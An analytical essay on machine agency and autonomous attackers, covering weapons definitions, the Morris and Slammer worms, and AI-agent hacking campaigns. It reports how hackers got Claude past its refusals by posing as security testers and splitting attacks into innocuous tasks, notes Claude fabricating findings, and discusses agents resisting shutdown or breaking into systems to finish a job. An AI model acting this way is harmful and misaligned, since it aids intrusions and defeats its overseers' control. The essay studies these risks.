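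In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) are agents, while those trained by supervised learning (matching correct answers) are not. Reinforcement learning takes into account what a system's outputs lead to. A chess program trained this way can learn to give up a rook to win the game later. A program that sorts photographs has nothing similar to learn, because how it sorts one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. By this standard, a model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, but developers move it closer to being one by training it further through trial and error on long tasks.

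Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that no single property will do and scores systems on five dimensions. Dung's own examples include bacteria, chess programs and video-game characters. Applied to the bacterium, the missile and the language-model agent, the dimensions give roughly this result:

| Dimension | Bacterium | Homing missile | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
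| Goal-directedness: seeks certain states and returns to them after a disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: starts its own behaviour, and learns about the world | Starts by itself, learns little | Needs a launch, learns nothing | Needs an instruction or a timer, learns as it works |
| Efficacy: affects the world without anyone's help | Yes | Yes | Depends on its connections |
| Planning: does one thing now for the sake of another later | No | No | Yes |
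| Intentionality: acts for reasons on which it can reflect | No | No | Disputed |

The dispute over intentionality is partly about how demanding the requirements should be. Butlin argues that a system acts for reasons if it predicts the effects of its possible actions, values the outcomes and chooses accordingly. Dung counts that as a more advanced kind of goal-directedness and looks for beliefs and the ability to reflect on reasons and reject them. Metabolism is not among the requirements in the table, although all living things meet the easiest ones.

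### A test with changed effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse can go left or right, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

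0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that somebody moves the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, and lets the mouse find this out over repeated trials. The chances swap, and a real mouse will start going left. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right will carry on as before, even though it got the cheese just as often until then. To tell the two apart, an observer has to change something.

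A thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because developers usually freeze what the system has learned when training ends. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

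An ordinary homing missile is like the thermostat. If a mechanic crosses the wires to its fins, it will steer away from the radar and keep doing so. A language-model agent can adapt while it works, without help from its designers, even though its model is frozen too. Suppose that on an unfamiliar computer, the usual command for deleting a file only hides it. If the agent checks the folder and finds the file still there, it can look for another command, because the record of the job so far is part of its input.

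Bacteria are a less clear case. Some will swim toward a chemical they can't digest, and these would fail this test as individuals and pass only if judged together with their evolution. Barandiaran and colleagues chose a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and it might well change course. So a system can pass the biological test and do poorly on this one, or the reverse.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the idea under the name "functional agency", which covers what a system does, regardless of whether it experiences anything. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises two objections. The formal version can identify an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another, even though both describe essentially the same situation. It also gives only a yes or no answer, when a measure of degree would suit the subject better.

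### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's moves and compares two hypotheses. On the device hypothesis, the system follows a rule that maps what it senses to what it does. On the agent hypothesis, it pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. Bayes' rule then combines what the observer believed beforehand with how well each hypothesis predicted the moves:

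odds of agent to device afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the moves if agent ÷ probability of the moves if device)

Suppose an airfield guard watches a small drone that could be flying a random pattern or heading for the radar mast. Most drones in the area are harmless, so the guard starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% probability, that this one is heading for the mast. The drone then makes ten turns, all toward the mast. An agent heading for the mast would make each of these turns with probability 0.9, and a device on a random pattern with probability 0.5. Each turn therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and ten turns multiply them by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The odds become 357 to 9, or about 40 to 1, a probability of 97.5%.

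After only five turns, the probability would have been 68%. If one of the ten turns had gone the wrong way, the probability would have been about 82%, because an agent makes such a turn with probability 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the turns are independent under each hypothesis.

Orseau and colleagues gave the device and agent hypotheses even odds at the start and tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the resulting odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. They also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because hardly any simple rule would have got it there. When the triangle followed the walls,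 the odds favoured a device, since the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" covers everything it did. When it headed for one balloon and then changed to another, they favoured an agent only if the agent hypothesis allowed for changes of goal.

The result depends on which devices the observer considers. If the guard considers a drone that always turns toward the strongest radar signal, that hypothesis also gives each turn a probability of 0.9, so the ten turns favour neither side and the odds stay at 1 to 9. A homing missile is much like the thermostat, because its guidance rule and the goal of reaching the radar predict the same flight. A language-model agent is more like the Go program. Nobody could predict its next command from the billions of numbers in its model, but assuming that it is trying to get into the payroll database may let an observer predict its next fifty commands fairly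 well.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method looks only at what a system actually did, so a rock that blocks a pipe perfectly by accident might count as an agent. They add that it reveals little about a system with a single choice between left and right, because no goal could make such a short description shorter. Their own test avoids both problems, but the observer must be able to change the system's surroundings, or at least know what would happen if they changed, and the guard at the airfield can only watch.

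### Whether an attacker needs to be alive

If the biological account is right, the homing missile is not an agent, but it can still find and destroy a radar station with no one at the controls. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that automata can carry out complex operations in the real world without human supervision. Of the six attack tasks, their conditions mainly affect deciding to attack, if a decision requires the decider to have something at stake. Choosing a target and a moment, carrying out the steps and getting past obstacles require information, skill and access, none of which depends on a metabolism. Influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, though the flu virus has no metabolism of its own.

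Part of Jaeger's argument does concern power. In 2023, Jaeger expected algorithms to keep relying on people to mediate their effect on the world. Agents now run commands on other people's computers, which contradicts at least the strong form of that prediction. Jaeger did allow for robots with moving parts, and people still have to provide the connections through which software acts. But they can do that once, in advance, without passing on each command.

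The claim about small worlds implies that machines are bad at overcoming unexpected obstacles, because nobody has defined those problems for them. GPT-6 Astra's test results support only a weaker version of the claim, since the model did worse when goals were vague but still completed many of the tasks. A computer network is also much closer to Jaeger's small world than a forest is, because it consists of programs and formal rules. However, an attack that requires fooling a suspicious accountant on the telephone takes place in the large world.

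A better argument for the biological account concerns motive. Jaeger writes that an algorithm can't want or need anything, because it is not alive. A bacterium always needs energy, so it acts without anyone starting it, and it dies if it stops. A language model needs nothing, so it does nothing until someone runs it and loses nothing if it stops halfway through a job. Any reason it has to start or continue must therefore come from people, through training, an instruction or a timer. A machine could have every skill an attack requires and never use them until someone supplied a reason.

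This explains why very capable models do nothing when nobody runs them. It also fits the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents told to act autonomously kept asking for more detailed instructions.

But a person can give an agent a reason to act once and have it last for years. A goal such as "keep this website running" is never finished, and a timer can restart the agent every half hour. An agent can't finish a job if somebody switches it off or it runs out of computing time, so staying on and gathering resources would help with almost any job. Kenton and colleagues mention both among the dangers of goal-directed systems. Unlike a bacterium, which seeks sugar to stay alive, an agent might try to stay on only to finish a spreadsheet. Somebody trying to switch it off could still meet the same resistance as if staying on were its own goal.

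The argument about motive requires a person to have supplied some reason to act, but it need not be a reason to attack. Somebody who asks an agent to repair a program has given it a reason to start, and a reason to keep trying when it needs a password it doesn't have. If the agent then breaks into another computer to get the password, its motive came from a person, as Jaeger would expect, but that person didn't choose the break-in.

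## Weapons and worms that need no operator

A landmine kills people when nobody is operating it, even though it has no goals, no model of the world and usually no electronics. In a common design, a weight of 5 to 15 kilograms on a pressure plate releases a firing pin, which sets off the charge. A soldier picks the field, buries the mine and arms it, and the victim triggers it by stepping on it.

Even a mine selects its targets in a limited sense. An anti-tank mine typically needs a load of well over 100 kilograms to set it off, so a truck triggers it but a person on foot usually doesn't. The designer made that choice by making the mechanism stiffer. The mine can't distinguish a tank from a farmer's tractor, which is also heavy enough to trigger it.

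Whether a person fires a weapon already matters in law. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines that explode when somebody steps on them, touches them or comes near. It doesn't ban the Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls, as long as a soldier watches the road and fires it by hand. The same Claymore with a tripwire is illegal for countries that joined the treaty, although it has the same explosive and causes the same wounds.

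A mine does very little of the attack, though, and other narrow weapons do a good deal more.

### A ship's gun and a radar hunter

Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980, is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. It is a six-barrelled gun with its own radars. When the crew leaves it in automatic mode, it works like this:

1. A search radar detects objects near the ship.
2. A computer compares each object's speed and course with preset limits, and works out whether the object could hit the ship.
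3. The gun turns toward the most urgent threat and fires once it is in range, at up to 75 rounds a second.
4. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim.
5. When the target is gone, the system looks for the next one.

Before an attack, the crew loads the Phalanx gun, decides when the situation is dangerous enough for automatic mode, and can order the gun to hold fire. They seldom have time for more, because Phalanx is effective at roughly a kilometre and a half, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds.

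The rule picks targets by their speed and course, so it can pick the wrong one. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired missiles at the battleship USS Missouri, which released clouds of metal strips to confuse the missiles' radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the strips. Four of its rounds hit the Missouri.

Harpy, an Israeli weapon from around 1990, is a small drone that searches for air-defence radars and destroys them with a warhead in its body. The drone that dived on a radar station in the earlier example about Yampolskiy and Aguirre was more or less a Harpy. Before launch, people specify the search area and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets. The drone then flies to the area and circles for hours, monitoring for radar signals. When it detects a match, it dives at the source. If the radar goes silent,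 the drone can pull up and resume its search.

A pilot usually fires an ordinary radar-homing missile at a radar that somebody has already detected, but the crew that launches a Harpy may not know whether there is a radar in the area. They choose the type of target and the area to search, and the drone looks for a target there to destroy.

None of these weapons learns in the field or can do a second kind of job. By Aguirre's definitions, Phalanx and Harpy have strong autonomy but almost no generality.

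### Official definitions

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override, so it covers Phalanx in automatic mode. The wording may change, because the president ordered the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to update the directive within 90 days.

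The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that the American definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in targeting, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written shortly before the 2023 revision, the directive requires a demanding review by senior officials before anyone develops an autonomous weapon, with some exemptions. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in it.

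The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a similar but more detailed definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it applies force when its sensor data fits a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The sensors can measure light, sound or weight, among other things.

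The ICRC says an autonomous weapon need not use AI. Its examples include mines, Phalanx-type ship guns and some Harpy-type drones. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen. The American directive doesn't apply to mines. A mine fits the directive's definition about as well as the ICRC's, so the directive seems to exclude mines as a matter of policy, not because of how they work.

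There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the terms. But the Pentagon and the ICRC agree on the main point. Both define these weapons by who or what selects the target and applies the force, and neither requires the weapon to be intelligent or to have its own goals.

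The ICRC's account of how armies use these weapons is less alarming than the definition might suggest. Armies generally aim them only at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can step in. Mines are the main exception. But the ICRC sees armies moving toward more kinds of target, more kinds of situation and more weapons for attack rather than defence.

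### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a panel of experts that monitors the UN arms embargo on Libya reported a possible use of weapons that attack without an operator. It wrote that in 2020, Libyan government forces had pursued the retreating troops and supply convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar with armed drones "or" with lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that carries an explosive charge and can use a camera to recognise targets. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, which it called "fire, forget and find". Newspapers around the world reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

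The report doesn't say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The word "or" leaves open whether the autonomous weapons or ordinary remotely piloted drones made any particular attack. A drone programmed to be able to attack without a link may not have been used that way, and the panel gave no evidence about which mode the operators had selected. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that the drone can't select a target and attack unless an operator presses a button, although its advertising had mentioned an autonomous mode.

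An outside observer could hardly tell whether a pilot controlled the drones in Libya, because piloted and autonomous drones may fly the same path and leave the same wreckage. The difference lies in software settings that the army has little reason to publish. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence that autonomous drones have hunted people. Harpy is much better evidence that a drone can find and attack a target by itself, because its makers sell it for that purpose.

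### Drones in Ukraine

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Hitting one target with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

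Drones rely most on software at the end of the flight. Jamming is often worst near the target, and a low-flying drone can lose its radio link behind a hill or a row of trees. Developers have therefore added software for the final approach. Once the pilot has found a vehicle and marked it on the screen, the software tracks it and steers the drone into it, often over the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. In a March 2025 CSIS report, Bondar estimated that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

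Drones that can lock on to a target can fly the final approach automatically, but they usually don't select the target. CSIS says that software for recognizing targets and helping with navigation is already routine. Recognition software may highlight something that looks like a tank, but a person still decides whether to hit it. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that only locks on to the pilot's choice is not an autonomous weapon, even if it flies the final approach alone.

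The main candidate for a more autonomous weapon is the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that it can search for and select targets by itself. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but is inconsistent about what that means. In one place, it says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia has come closest. In another, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The first statement is more specific and probably safer to rely on. Russia and Ukraine are also at war, so both have reasons to exaggerate their own technology or the enemy's.

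Bondar and Mande's main argument is that examining only the drone may miss where decisions are made. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians into one picture of the battlefield and helps units coordinate. CSIS expects such software eventually to assign targets and decide when to strike and with what. A drone might then fly to a target that this software had picked, but not count as autonomous by itself because it hadn't made the choice. CSIS wants the American definition to cover that software as well as the weapon.

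That seems right, and it is a practical form of the problem that Toner raised about bureaucracies.

### Two worms

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-spreading program, or worm, from a computer at MIT. The usual estimate is that it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, though nobody counted them. Many became uselessly slow overnight.

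The worm had several ways to break into a machine, and if one failed, it tried another. It could exploit a debugging feature in the standard email program. On some machines, it could send an overlong message to a program that gave out information about users, which caused the machine to run the worm's instructions. It could also guess passwords, first trying easy guesses such as the user's name spelled backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's dictionary.

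The Morris worm found its targets by reading files on each infected machine that listed other machines, especially those that let the infected machine log in without a password. Morris could not have known the names of most of these machines. The worm also disguised itself as an ordinary program and kept changing its process number (the label the system uses to track a running program), which made it harder to notice.

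A precaution Morris took made the worm so damaging. The worm checked whether each machine was already running a copy, and if so, one of the copies would normally stop. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would make this check, and they piled up until the machines could do little except run them. When he realised this, a friend anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help.

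An American court convicted Morris of breaking into computers. On appeal in 1991, his lawyers argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The judges replied that he had meant to get into the computers without permission, and that the law required no more.

Slammer, from 2003, was much simpler and much faster. It was 376 bytes long, small enough to fit in a single packet of data. The packet exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. An infected machine did nothing but send copies of the packet to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

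David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues measured how fast the Slammer worm spread in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. After three minutes, the worm was sending more than 55 million packets a second. It infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

A short calculation gives nearly the same speed. Suppose that *N* machines are vulnerable, that each infected machine tries *s* addresses per second, and that there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses. Early on, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected,

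doubling time ≈ ln 2 × 2³² / (*s* × *N*)

With 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one in every 57,000 random addresses belongs to a vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues put the average early rate at about 4,000 attempts per second per machine, so each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. Each victim immediately began scanning too, so the total doubled in about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. The calculation does not include any measure of skill. The worm succeeded because it tried a great many addresses and tens of thousands of machines had the same flaw.

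Slammer's traffic put thousands of Bank of America cash machines out of service, disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, and disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, when the reactor was already shut down. It did this although the worm contained no instruction to damage anything. Nobody has publicly identified its author.

Neither worm learned anything. Programmers had written every trick in advance, and each copy repeated the same code until somebody removed it.

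### Who did what

The table shows how people and machines divide the six tasks. "Rule" means a person set a general rule in advance and the machine applied it to the particular case.

| Case | Deciding to attack | Target | Moment | Steps | Obstacles | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Person | Rule (weight, place) | Victim | Machine | Nobody | Stays armed, explodes once |
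| Phalanx, automatic mode | Person | Rule (speed, course) | Machine | Machine | Machine corrects its aim | Machine, until people must reload |
| Harpy | Person | Rule (signal, area) | Machine | Machine | Machine resumes its search if the radar goes silent | Machine, for a few hours and one strike |
| Kargu-2, if the UN panel is right | Person | Rule (appearance) | Machine | Machine | Machine copes without a radio link | One strike |
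| Ukrainian drone with lock-on | Person | Person | Person | Pilot, then machine | Pilot, then machine if jammed | Crew |
| Morris worm | Person | Rule (machines listed in files) | Machine | Machine | Machine, from a fixed set of methods | Machine |
| Slammer | Person | Rule (random addresses) | Machine | Machine | Nobody | Machine |

A person decided to attack in every row, though Morris decided only to break in, not to disable anything. How much of the rest the machine does has little to do with how advanced it is. People do the most with the newest weapon here, the Ukrainian drone, and almost nothing after releasing a 376-byte program from 2003. The drone's crew could have used a cruder, more autonomous weapon. They use a pilot because a battlefield contains friendly troops, civilians and decoys, and picking the right target among them is difficult.

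The obstacles column shows the limits of narrow attack programs. Slammer had one way in, and network operators could stop most of it by blocking one kind of traffic. Morris's worm had several, but programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere worked out how each one functioned and circulated repairs within about a day. The worm could not respond, because it could use only the methods Morris had written. Getting past defences that the author didn't foresee takes something closer to a human hacker's ability, and language models have made programs more capable of this.

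### The reply that somebody decided earlier

A defender of the tool view can accept the whole table and answer, as with the order to attack any bank with a certain weakness, that each "rule" is a choice a person made earlier. The ICRC, which campaigns against many of these weapons, takes a similar line. In its 2025 paper, it insists that a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack, though some people say that the weapons make "decisions". Its reason is mainly legal. The laws of war place duties on people, and the ICRC doesn't want commanders to hand those duties to a machine and then deny responsibility for the result.

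But the ICRC also wrote, in a 2021 position, that the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC (2026) repeated in March that the user can't determine these things in advance. This is consistent with a person deciding on the attack if deciding on an attack and choosing its target are separate tasks. Similarly, a radio station that promises a prize to the tenth caller decides to give a prize and how to find the winner, but doesn't choose the particular person who wins.

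When nobody knew of the target, how well the reply works depends on whether the person would have chosen it if they had seen it. A Phalanx crew does not know in advance about a particular missile, but they would certainly want it shot down, so it is natural to call the gun an extension of their decision. A Harpy that finds an unknown enemy radar in the desert is much the same. But if the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital since the launch, the crew might well have called off the strike had they known, and the drone cannot take the hospital into account.

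The claim that people chose all the targets in advance is harder to defend in other cases. The soldier in Johnson's landmine example may have wanted to stop an infantry company, and would have been horrified to kill a child. Slammer's author could not have listed a hundred of its victims, and perhaps did not know that a nuclear plant was running the software it attacked. The crew of the Jarrett had decided to protect the ships around them, but their gun hit one of those ships, the Missouri, which the crew had not chosen as a target.

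A more careful defender of the tool view would say that nobody chose the Missouri, not even the gun, which only followed a rule, just as the radio station's telephone didn't choose Mrs Hughes. This is a fair point. If choosing requires understanding what one is choosing, then no one chose the targets of some of these attacks. But a defender who says this concedes, as Johnson did with the landmine, that a machine can attack with no one operating it. The tool view is then reduced to the claim that somebody started the machine and should answer for what it does. That can be true, apart from difficult cases like Matthias's responsibility gap, but the comparison with a gun is still weak, because an ordinary gun doesn't find people its owner has never heard of.

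The reply also gets weaker as the rule gets looser. The person's decision is just as real under a loose rule, but it settles much less of what happens. "Any missile coming at this ship in the next hour" leaves little open, while "any machine on the internet that runs this program, for as long as copies exist" leaves open nearly everything that a victim would care about.

### Attempts to keep people in the decision

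Many of the ICRC's proposals would tighten the rule. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, on how long and over how wide an area they operate, and on their use where there are civilians. It also recommends supervision by someone who can switch the weapon off. A commander who sends a Harpy to search a stretch of desert for one hour leaves much less to the machine than one who sends the same drone to search a province all day.

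Governments have so far failed to turn such proposals into a treaty. In November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a five-day review conference in Geneva. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from the conference that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused the word "negotiate" in the final report. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could block such a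 mandate again.

In the same week, President Trump met China's President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a narrower version from the interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

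Bessent's two versions have very different consequences for these weapons. If a human must take part in every military decision, Phalanx in automatic mode is hard to justify, since the gun selects each target and fires without human approval. If a human must only take part in launching a major operation, every weapon in the table already complies, because a person laid the mine, switched on the gun and launched the Harpy. Under this second version, people would still decide whether to attack, which no machine in the table has done, but machines could take over the other five tasks.

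Worms mostly fall outside these efforts. The Geneva convention covers conventional weapons, and the Pentagon's directive exempts cyber weapons from its review, even though the Slammer worm selected and infected tens of thousands of targets in ten minutes without an operator.

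## Hacking campaigns that people start and AI carries out

Getting past defences that a worm's author hadn't foreseen used to take a skilled person who could read the error message and try something else. Since 2025, hackers have been handing much of that work to language-model agents. People started all the attacks in this section, but their involvement afterwards ranged from approving each stage to, on some accounts, none.

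### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a handful of them.

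The work passed back and forth between the model and its operators:

1. A person entered a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, often in several organisations at once.
3. Claude prepared a way in and wrote a report. A person read the report and approved the break-in.
4. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other login details and worked out what each one opened. A person reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
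5. Claude went through databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. A person made the final decision about what to take.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Two examples in the report suggest that the human share was even smaller when measured by time. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, with two to ten minutes of human work. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, with five to twenty minutes of human work. The person accounts for 3 to 5% of the total time if Claude's shortest time is paired with the person's shortest and its longest with the person's longest.

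These percentages don't measure who was in charge. A judge may spend ten minutes approving a search that takes twenty officers all day, but the search still depends on the judge's approval. The hackers chose the compromise described earlier, in which a person approves only the risky steps.

The approvals also compensated for the model's mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Somebody had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

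The hackers had to deceive the model too, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing clients' defences. Their software also divided the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. This was close to the hypothetical attack discussed earlier in connection with Drexler, which combined several limited services.

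Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report named no victims and included none of the technical traces, such as file names or network addresses, that would let other investigators check its account. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that researchers also thought the "autonomous" campaign had taken significant human work. Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so its estimate may leave out the hours they spent choosing targets, building their software and using the stolen access afterwards.

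### From approvals to a single launch

Google described a faster operation in September 2026. A criminal apparently after money had broken into an organisation's cloud computers that spring and used them to attack others. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built a system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents, and the system stole thousands of login details in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the agents managed the search for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose, without manual intervention.

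Here the person seems to have written the instructions in advance instead of approving each stage. A thief who wants thousands of passwords from anybody has less to lose from a mistake than a spy who wants one company's secrets. Reports differ on who made the first break-in. SiliconANGLE says the attacker broke in and then assembled the system, while ITPro attributes the break-in to AI agents in its opening sentence.

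The attack on Taiwan's government lasted longer, running for four days at the start of July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream published an analysis on 12 August. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026) reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation then spread to the nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some of the government's suppliers.

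Dream learned all this from 1,395 of the attackers' working files, which it found in an online archive. The attackers had built their system from two free packages, Hermes and OpenClaw. The agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues also ran on OpenClaw but showed much less initiative. Newer models and the attackers' preparation may each explain part of the difference. Dream said that building a system that works at this level takes careful adjustment to the task and more effort than just running a model.

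People disagree about how much of the targeting the agents did. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) says they chose which systems to map and when to expand into new sectors. But it also quotes Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, as saying that "humans still selected the targets, defined the objectives, assembled the framework". Both could be true if a person chose Taiwan's government as the target and the agents identified its computers. It is less clear whether a person or the agents chose to move on to the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Tenable observes that the order of targets matches what Chinese intelligence is known to want from Taiwan, and treats this as a clue to who was behind the attack, but the clue is much weaker if the agents set the order themselves.

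A hacker who began on 25 September seems to have done even less after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes how the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks. They succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker paid about $5,000 to use the models, or roughly $50 per successful break-in and $4 per attempt.

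The agents failed about eleven times out of twelve, but at that price the hacker could ignore the failures.

The most automated hacking campaigns now involve less human work than before, but many hackers in 2026 still did most of the work themselves. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three attacks on Japan that the security company TrendAI reconstructed from the hackers' exposed servers. In one, a system of 44 agents handled everything from the first search for weaknesses to the final report, and tested the defences of at least 19 organisations. In another, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and write tools faster. In the third, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

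### The system Google called exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google said it had found hackers automating a whole attack "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, gives the fullest account. Google's analysts named the system exploit_agent. When a software company repairs a flaw, the repair shows where the flaw was, so the system continuously compares widely used programs before and after repairs to identify the flaws. It then writes an attack and launches it without human approval.

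This gives defenders very little time. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, explained in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that a repair becomes public as soon as a company releases it but protects only those who have installed it. Defenders had six months to install the repair before the Slammer worm spread.

The evidence that hackers used exploit_agent also shows what people did for it. A configuration file with comments in Russian included an instruction to enter API keys there rather than in a chat. An API key is a code that gives a program access to an account with an AI company, so a person had to supply the accounts. Data about victims on the same server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which suggests that a person also picked the country and industries. Somebody also wrote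 the system, or at least assembled it, and switched it on.

Google's phrase "without a human in the loop" is fair if it refers only to what happens after the launch. Costello described the finding more carefully, as a system that someone had set up to turn a published fix into "an attempted break-in" without a person directing each step.

The table divides the six tasks between people and machines, as far as the evidence allows. "Rule" means the same as in the earlier table.

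| Case | Deciding to attack | Target | Moment | Steps | Obstacles | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Person | Person | Person approves each break-in | Machine | Machine, with a person checking its results | Machine, between approvals |
| Six-hour credential theft | Person | Rule (written instructions) | Machine, after launch | Machine, perhaps after a first break-in by a person | Machine | Machine |
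| Taiwan | Person | Person, then partly machine | Machine, after launch | Machine | Machine | Machine, for four days |
| 1,200 websites | Person | Unclear | Machine, after launch | Machine | Machine | Machine, for weeks |
| exploit_agent | Person | Rule (newly repaired software, apparently French sites) | Machine, when a repair appears | Machine | Machine | Machine |

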